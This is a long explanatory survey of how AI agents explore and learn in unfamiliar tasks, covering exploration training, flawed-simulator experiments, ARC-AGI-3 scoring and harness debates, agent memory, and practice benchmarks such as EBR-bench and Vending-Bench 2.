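Lu and colleagues used GPT-4, now an old model. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The method solved all 100 problems within 150 operations each. On average, it reached a 100% success rate 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. A program can also solve the game by trying every possibility, which takes at most 1,152 operations, so the model's judgement saved time but was not needed to find a solution.

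A text game about finding a coin in a large building is closer to a case where the route is unknown in advance. Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method tested that found the game's long optimal paths. Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its last failed attempt before trying again, had the same number of steps but did not find them.

The method depends on returning to an earlier situation. A harness can easily restore a computer program or a saved game, but a chemist can't restore a sample that an experiment has used up. The model's idea of what is interesting may also be too narrow. In Molinaro and colleagues' potion game, models settled on far fewer goals than people did, which gives some reason to worry about this.

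### Training agents to explore

Agents usually learn from rewards for finishing tasks, not for exploring. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes agents explore less. They placed agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games with no task and told them to explore for up to 100 steps. They then measured each agent's coverage, which is the share of a list of checkpoints that it discovered. The checkpoints included important objects, places and possible actions.

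The small model Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after training that rewarded only finished tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% with no special training from the researchers, so not all language models share this weakness.

Poor exploration was worse than none. When Qwen3-4B explored first and then attempted a task with a summary of what it had found, its success rate fell by 2.2 points on average. When it used a summary from Claude Opus 4.5 instead, its success rate rose by 8.6 points.

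Ye and colleagues then trained agents on a mixture of five task attempts to every exploration attempt. On exploration attempts, the reward *R* was simply the coverage. The training compares several attempts in the same environment and gives each an advantage:

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

If four attempts cover 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the checkpoints, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions from the last attempt and less likely to repeat those from the first. These are the resulting success rates for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three kinds of environment:

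| Rewards in training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Finished tasks | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training agents on both tasks and exploration worked best, and it helped even when they had no separate time to explore. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while agents trained on both repeated an action 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of errors.

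Most of the improvement over the untrained model still came from task rewards, and the exploration reward added only a few points. The exploration reward also required a list of what there was to find, which researchers can write for a simulated kitchen but not for an unknown route. The method is therefore useful only if agents trained with it still explore where no list exists. The agents did cope better with altered versions of the household tasks, which is encouraging, but these were fairly close to the training tasks.

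### Few experiments and a faulty simulator

Coverage is a sensible aim when an agent can make many observations. When it can run only a few experiments, it has to choose the most informative ones. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this with a standard laboratory problem. The agent heats one side of a plate of unknown material and has to report how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. For each property, the agent gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

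The agent starts with the results of one experiment and can design four more. It also has a simulator, which it fits to the measurements to estimate the properties. In some tasks, the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint in the plate or conductivity that rises with temperature. Nobody tells the agent about the omission, and the simulator often still fits the measurements well. In one example, a nearly perfect fit gave a conductivity that was 12% too low.

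Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each. Most could cope with uninformative data or pick the right simulator from several. When the only simulator lacked some physics, however, most models gave confident wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did not, and their experiments differed from those of Claude Opus 5.5, as the results on these tasks show:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
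|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true value | 94% | 99% | 62% |
| Attempts that named the missing physics | 66% | 89% | 35% |
| Attempts with a low-power heating experiment | 70% | 50% | 8% |
| Attempts that relied on a single set of data | 96% | 94% | 39% |

Gentle heating is useful because it keeps the plate near room temperature, where a simulator that ignores temperature effects is accurate. In one task, the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.68 to 0.72. A line through Opus's own two estimates would have given 0.71, so Opus had nearly enough evidence but did not use it.

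When Opus correctly identified the missing physics, its ranges still contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it did not identify the missing physics, because its experiments avoided the conditions in which the simulator was wrong.

Weston and colleagues then gave hints to Opus and two smaller Claude models. Advising them to widen their ranges changed nothing. Advising them to look for conditions in which the simulator was accurate, as Astra had done, cut the typical error by more than half for two of the three. But the ranges also narrowed, and contained the true value barely more often. The second hint worked best when the task required only gentle heating. It did not help agents find a glued joint, which requires comparing temperatures at different depths.

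More reasoning greatly helped some models. At a higher setting, Opus wrote about 47,000 tokens per attempt instead of 3,500, and 97% of its ranges contained the true value. This supports the idea that models can explore badly because they decide too quickly. But only 38% of Qwen3.8-27B's ranges contained it, even though that model wrote about 70,000 tokens per attempt. Even at its maximum setting, Opus rarely ran gentle experiments. It did better mainly by working out which of its existing data to trust.

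The study covers only one kind of experiment, and the flaws hidden in it are well-known pitfalls of the method, so a model's training data may have described how to avoid them. A flaw that nobody has described would probably be harder to handle.

Agents can also be too suspicious of a simulator. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a simulator for choosing between designs of computer systems that run language models. The simulator had a flaw that distorted its predictions in every case but changed which design looked best in only some. Models that identified the flaw did not always choose correctly, and even the strongest models sometimes rejected correct recommendations. Reviewing their decisions helped the strongest models restore some of the good choices, but led several other models to make new mistakes.

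## Discovering hidden rules and hidden aims in unfamiliar games

The agents in the heated-plate experiment knew which properties they had to estimate, and their simulator modeled most of the physics correctly. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, a player has to discover both the rules and the aim from the same few moves. The best language models scored 0.5% or less at release, but by November one had scored 100%. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how ARC Prize scores a game and how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep.

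### What the player sees

Each game is a series of levels. On every turn, the player sees a grid of cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes as a short animation, and chooses one action. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In the prompt, models were told little more than that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, a model then receives only a text version of the grid and the current level number. Models aren't told that their score depends on how many actions they take.

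The designers withhold the rules to measure how well a player can build a world model from scratch, and they withhold the aim to test whether the player can work out the goal. A single sentence such as "make the shapes match" would give away much of the problem. For the same reason, the games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, players need to know only very basic things, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall or bounce.

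The designers also tried to make every game different from the others. To test this, they checked whether two games could both be solved by one program at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, in paid sessions of 90 minutes. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and none of them had seen it before. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Altogether, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the benchmark includes 135 of those games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The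 private games are harder than the public ones and include mechanics not found in them.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that at least two people solved each one, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

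level score = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent earns (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would earn 10%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing the rest of the game.

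In ARC Prize's own tests, the agent that needs 100 actions would score zero, because the testers save money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the baseline, which here would be 50 actions. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, which makes 15 in all. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

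(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

although it completed three of the five levels. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15, or 40%, in this example. The final result is the average over all games. A very low result can thus hide some understanding, while a result near 100% is possible only if an agent finishes nearly every level about as efficiently as a successful person.

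Under this rule, only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes before making one.

### How the spring models misread the games

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Of the next versions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the scores were so low. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had programming agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

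Most often, a model noticed what an action did, which is part of a game's transition rule, but didn't work out what the action was for. In a game called cd82, Opus knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. But it didn't discover that the aim was to reproduce the picture in the corner, and it never combined the two actions to do so.

The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout. Elsewhere, the models thought they were playing Tetris, Pong, Frogger or Sokoban. This prior knowledge misled them, and they spent their moves testing rules from those games.

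Even winning a level could mislead a model. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models as one of compression, or reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus compressed too readily and confidently acted on false rules. GPT-5.5 hardly compressed at all. In ar25, a game about reflection, it correctly named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. The models therefore needed different advice, as Opus had to test its theory while GPT-5.5 had to commit to one.

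Some of GPT-5.5's wavering may have come from losing its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded OpenAI's models' private reasoning after every action, so a model might have to work out the same thing again on the next move. The analysis of GPT-5.5 was also based on a separate run that prompted it to describe its thinking, because it didn't return its reasoning in the official run.

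### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier requests and uses compaction.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
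|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize published the July figure for Opus in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher October and November scores in *Results*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the Standard scores for the same models.

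OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% score. Many news reports compare that score with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement for two months. The choice of harness can also change which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter.

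### What Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra's notes look quite unlike the reasoning of the spring models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do next. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. It also listed the coordinates of the cell to click for each control. In wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

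Most of a grid's 4,096 cells have no bearing on the next move. A dozen symbols that capture the relevant cells are far easier to plan with, and they fit in the notes that the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. However, the notes may be a result of understanding the game rather than a cause. Giving them to a weaker model would be one way to test this.

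With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a successful model to explore much more than a person. ARC Prize instead observed that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

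The comparison with people has some weak points. The human baseline for a level leaves out everyone who got stuck, and for the last levels of a hard game it may come from as few as two people. Astra could think without limit between moves, whereas the testers had about 20 minutes per game. The run that scored 99.9% also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. These points don't change the main finding that Astra worked out hidden rules and aims from fewer observations than a typical successful person.

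When Astra could also run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, it built its world model as software. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added combat rules, a model of how the patrols moved, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such help.

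### Scores at different reasoning settings

Users can set how much reasoning Astra does before it replies. ARC Prize ran six settings in both harnesses. The costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
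| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning generally helped a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at "max".

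Memory was probably the bottleneck. If a model keeps its reasoning between moves, it can interpret the game once. Otherwise, it has to reinterpret the game from its notes after each move, and extra reasoning helps it do so. The token counts fit this explanation. When Astra solved a game at the same setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Astra was certainly doing a lot of computation even at the "none" setting, since that run cost more than any other run with the adapter. It may have worked through the games in the visible text it wrote with its moves, and its training in reasoning presumably also improved the moves it chose without writing anything first. The run therefore doesn't show that the games need no reasoning.

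Oddly, the table shows Astra doing twice as well at "none" as at "low" in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the harness keeps what the model writes openly and drops what it writes privately. At "none", Astra may have put its thinking in the open text, while at "low" it may have put the same thinking in private text and lost it. That would make the gap another effect of memory, but nobody has tested the idea.

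The table also doesn't show how much each part of the adapter contributes. The adapter both preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. At the "none" setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so something else must account for much of the 61-point gap there.

Memory alone was not enough for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% on the easier public games when OpenAI gave it the same two features. Astra needed the adapter to get from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the weaker Sol fell far short with similar help, so Constantin goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model in the title.

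Astra must have chosen its moves well, because an agent that perfectly remembered useless moves would still score badly. But the score is limited evidence of how well Astra explored, because it combines moves made to learn the rules with moves made to carry out a plan. Astra may have explored less than people did, or found shorter solutions once it knew the rules. Comparing its play with the shortest possible solution to each level would help distinguish these explanations.

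Astra's training could also have included many similar games. It can't have memorized the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize believes that models trained, deliberately or not, on so many puzzles like those in the earlier benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that the private puzzles were no longer really new. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. ARC Prize reports no such sign from Astra. If Astra did train on similar games, it would still have learned to find hidden rules, but that skill might not extend far beyond games of this type.

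### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize at first published official scores only from its minimal harness, because it worried that people who build a more elaborate one can put their own understanding of the games into it. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. Neither game is among the three that the researchers worked from, so the harness seems to have helped on one unfamiliar game and not on another. ARC Prize took these results as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the evidence is weaker than that.

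By the end of July, the self-reported scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* included several between 99% and 100%, all on the public games. Many of these systems learn the rules in much the same way:

1. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program.
2. The harness runs the program on all the moves so far and checks whether it reproduces what happened.
3. If the program gets something wrong, the model revises it, which costs no moves.
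4. Once the program fits the record, the agent searches inside it for a sequence of moves that should win.
5. The agent plays those moves, and goes back to revising if the game does anything unexpected.

This procedure addresses the failures of the spring models, because a vague theory can't run as a program and a false one soon contradicts the record. It can also raise scores substantially. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a harness from NVIDIA, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 99% with two Claude models, though they reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result.

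Another NVIDIA system, AVO, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5 in August. It gives the model a lasting memory and adds a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA (2026) contrasts the 100% with a "30% model baseline" and argues that the design of the whole system matters, not just the model. But this comparison exaggerates what AVO added, because AVO's score is for the 25 public games, while the 30% appears to be ARC Prize's official result for Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones.

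NVIDIA has a reasonable case that AVO is a general system, because it first used AVO to speed up programs for its processors and changed only the tools and the scoring for the games. But results on public games can't show whether AVO is general, since anyone building a harness can study those games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes another harness of this kind, acknowledges that only the private games can show whether its tools are general or have been indirectly adapted to the public ones.

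OpenAI instead argued that testing the model without its two features measures a version that nobody uses. The features contain no advice about games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize began publishing scores both with and without these settings.

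ARC Prize still has a good argument for the Standard harness. The harness supplies all the information a player needs, and a truly general system should be able to decide what to write down. Astra's score of 62.7% shows that it often can't do this well enough. The Standard harness is the better test for comparing models from different companies.

The score with the adapter is more informative about whether agents can discover hidden rules and aims. People remember what they were thinking on their last move, and so does an agent in ordinary use. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts and adds no information about the game. But if a harness contains strategies for this kind of puzzle, the people who wrote it may have made some of the discoveries.

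### Systems that ran offline

The ARC Prize competition tests such harnesses on games that their builders can't study. Entrants have to run everything on limited hardware without an internet connection, so they can't use a model like Astra. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026. The winning entries are open source. No one won the $700,000 grand prize.

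*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is not the final ranking. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics processor with a nine-hour limit. The agent tests one idea about the rules at a time with a short batch of moves. It then saves the ideas it has confirmed or ruled out, along with any useful scripts, to files that remain available when its context window fills up. Playing the test games does not change the model's weights, so everything the agent learns about a game is in the context and the files.

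The list of ruled-out ideas is a simple way to counter GPT-5.5's tendency to return to old questions, but Frieder doesn't credit any single component with the result. The system also depended on extra reinforcement learning and on considerable engineering to make the model run fast enough.

These results weaken the claim that harnesses only work on games their builders have seen. A modest model with the right procedure did better on this benchmark than any frontier model had done in the Standard harness by July. But the teams knew what kind of game to expect and spent months preparing for it. Their scores show what people and models can build together for one type of problem, but not that a model can handle an unfamiliar situation unprepared.

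### Deterministic games with a definite end

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that it amounts to human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one clear observation can refute a rule. This is why checking a program against the record works so well. In a laboratory or a business, the same action may succeed one day and fail the next, so one failure would not prove a theory wrong.

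The aims are also easier to find than most. Every level has exactly one aim, which the designers chose and at least two people have reached. The game moves to the next level as soon as the player succeeds, so an agent that wins by accident learns that it has won and can work out why. A researcher looking for a better way to train a model may get no such signal. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can produce new ideas rather than apply known ones.

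## Memory and persistence over long attempts

ARC Prize's testers had about 20 minutes for each game. Other goals take hours or months, and an agent may fail many times on the way. When nobody knows how to reach the goal, the agent learns mainly from those failures, because each one rules something out.

An agent can also easily lose track of its failed steps, because it usually undoes them before trying something else, and nothing in the work then records them. Successful steps often remain visible. When the burglar sets a clicking dial correctly, it stays where it is, and when a programming agent repairs a function, the repair stays in the file.

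A language model tends to choose whatever looks most plausible given its history *h*, so an agent that forgets a failed attempt is likely to repeat it. If the failure drops out of *h*, the same idea looks as plausible as before. A model that picks this idea 90% of the time will try it nine times on average before it picks anything else. Forgetting would do limited harm if agents guessed at random. A burglar guessing the right setting on a dial with 100 settings needs 100 trials on average if he forgets which ones he has tried, instead of about 50.

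### Where an agent can keep what it has learned

| Form of memory | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The exact text of recent work | Anything that no longer fits |
| Compaction | A shorter stand-in for the old record | Details that the stand-in leaves out |
| Written notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | Whatever it did not think worth writing |
| Saved files | Complete logs, programs and data | Little, but the agent has to find the right part again |
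| Changes to the weights | General skills and habits | The exact details of each attempt, and sometimes older skills |

*TextQuests* (Center for AI Safety, 2025) tests the context window on its own, using 25 text adventures from the 1980s that can take people over 30 hours and need hundreds of precise actions. The agent has to learn by trial and error in a single session, without external tools. Solutions to such old games have circulated for decades, so a good score could also come from having seen them in training.

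Models have become better at using long contexts. Willison suggests that GPT-6 Astra may have overcome a lasting difficulty in processing them. But no context window is long enough for every attempt, so the agent or its harness eventually has to select what to keep.

Deciding what to keep is especially hard when the route is unknown, because compaction and notes both require the model to judge what will matter before it knows how the work will turn out. A chemist might not mention a strange colour she saw in a flask when she summarises her work, because it has nothing to do with her current theory. If the theory fails a week later, that colour may be the best clue she had.

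An agent that saves its history to files can store everything and decide later what to read. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness of this kind, from the company's software kit for building agents. It keeps the history in an external log, and the agent retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind the harness, two specialized harnesses with similar scores used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this method. The agent also wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games. It still has to know what to search the log for, which is difficult if it has forgotten that something happened.

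Updating the weights is the only form of memory in the table that changes the model itself. Test-time training, for example, briefly trains a model on the task it is working on. A system using this method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. But lessons stored across millions of weights are hard to inspect or correct, and training on a new task can weaken older skills. The agents in the tests below had fixed weights, so they could carry lessons forward only as text or files.

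### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its earlier reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI measured how much a model can lose when its harness discards parts of its memory. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages (rolling truncation), so Sol gradually lost its early moves too.

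OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

Sol also learned more over time and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction may have helped partly because rolling truncation keeps the context window nearly full for much of a game, which can make a model perform slightly worse.

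The comparison changes both settings, so it does not show how much of the gain came from each. It is still good evidence about memory, because the model was the same in both tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts such settings as fair because they were not developed for the benchmark and any user can turn them on. He does want testers to report the settings and the cost.

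How an agent organizes its memory can matter even more. Using Zeng and colleagues' harness, which records a game's rules as a program, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, again with reruns of the low-scoring ones. The harness also prescribes a method of investigation, so the score cannot be attributed to memory alone. ARC Prize found that Astra needed only preserved reasoning and compaction to reach 99.9%.

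### Practising a board game

Keeping a record of one game is easier than learning from many. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models get better at a task by repeating it. The models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a wilderness exploration board game that Epoch chose because it is obscure and involves very little spatial reasoning. Epoch uses the opening segment, which covers five in-game days and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

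A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, such as completing missions. The agent receives the rules, a map and a way to look up cards, but it has to discover the objectives itself. It plays the same segment many times and can take notes. Only the last few playthroughs count towards its score, so it can use the earlier ones for practice.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly level over runs of 10 and 30 playthroughs. All three were far below an expert's 20 objectives. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher.

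The models mostly went wrong in a part of the game called fatigue. A player starts each day with a deck of 24 cards, and threats such as wild animals remove cards from it. The day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + *f*)

where *f* is the average number of cards lost to fatigue in a round. An expert loses about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 that random play achieves. They had about half the expert's time to pursue objectives, and repeated play did not teach them to protect it.

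Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

Epoch later introduced a better measure of learning. An agent's learning score is its best result in the last two of ten playthroughs, minus its best result when it has only two playthroughs and must score well immediately. Using the best of two in both cases avoids counting the benefit of extra attempts as learning. An agent that learns nothing and has a 20% chance of a good result in each playthrough has a 36% chance of at least one good result in two playthroughs and an 89% chance in ten.

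By this measure, the models' learning scores in July were about zero or negative. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting by October, and other frontier models two to three.

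The latest results overturn the finding from the launch. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's five objectives also look like a substantial improvement, so whether these three models were first may depend on the setting.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven. Epoch measures their improvement by subtracting their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the scored ones. Players knew that the first two did not count, so they may have held back and appeared to learn more than they did. If so, the newest models are closer to people than they appear in this comparison. The sample was also small, with 13 of the 15 participants finishing.

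The benchmark also shows that a longer record can lower an agent's score. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better, or almost three objectives, when its harness compacted the record at 250,000 tokens instead of about 880,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse with the lower limit. GPT-5.5 apparently played better with a short summary and Claude Fable 5 with the full text, so no single setting suits every agent.

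According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, a strategy the best human player had also found. Earlier models used the card but did not work out how to get the most from it.

Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the strategy that the benchmark is meant to measure. The ban is reasonable for a test of broad learning, but it also removes some good evidence of discovery, because an agent that doesn't know the route in advance has to find powerful moves that nobody pointed out.

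### Better models and models that improve with practice

Models also improved quickly at another card game in 2026, but here the improvement was from earlier frontier models to later ones. *Slay the Spire* is a video game in which the player builds a deck while fighting up a tower. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart add that GPT-6 Astra wins 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

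These gains came from new models. A win rate measures how well a model plays, not whether it improved from its first run to its last. A model that achieves ten objectives in every game of *Earthborne Rangers* is a better player than one that rises from four to eight, but only the second has learned from practice. The difference matters when the route is unknown because the agent has to learn while it works and cannot wait for its developer to train a successor.

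Prior knowledge also helps more in *Slay the Spire*, which came out nearly a decade ago. To check how much, Epoch had models play the sequel, which launched in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. OpenAI also points to a recording of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomized challenge in the sequel, which came out after Sol's training data ended. The models' skill therefore carries over to a new game of a familiar kind, which is useful but different from improving through practice.

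Older evidence suggested that people made better use of long attempts than agents did. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared early agents with human experts on machine learning problems. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

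Newer agents seem to gain more from long runs. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures progress on tasks that occupy an agent for at least 12 hours. Average performance closely follows a log-sigmoid curve, which rises slowly, then faster, then levels off as the logarithm of time increases. Learning speed within a run appears to double about every three months across model generations. Newer models may therefore both start at a higher level and learn better during a task, which would fit the recent results on EBR-bench.

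But an average over many tasks can be smooth even if single runs jump forward or get stuck, so the owner of a stalled agent could not use the curve to judge whether another ten hours would help. A rising score can also come from trying many things and keeping the best, as in the example with the ten games.

### A simulated year in business

Board games end after a few hours of play, whereas Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent a simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent is told exactly how its success will be measured, but has to find its own way to earn money.

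The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries may arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand expensive refunds.

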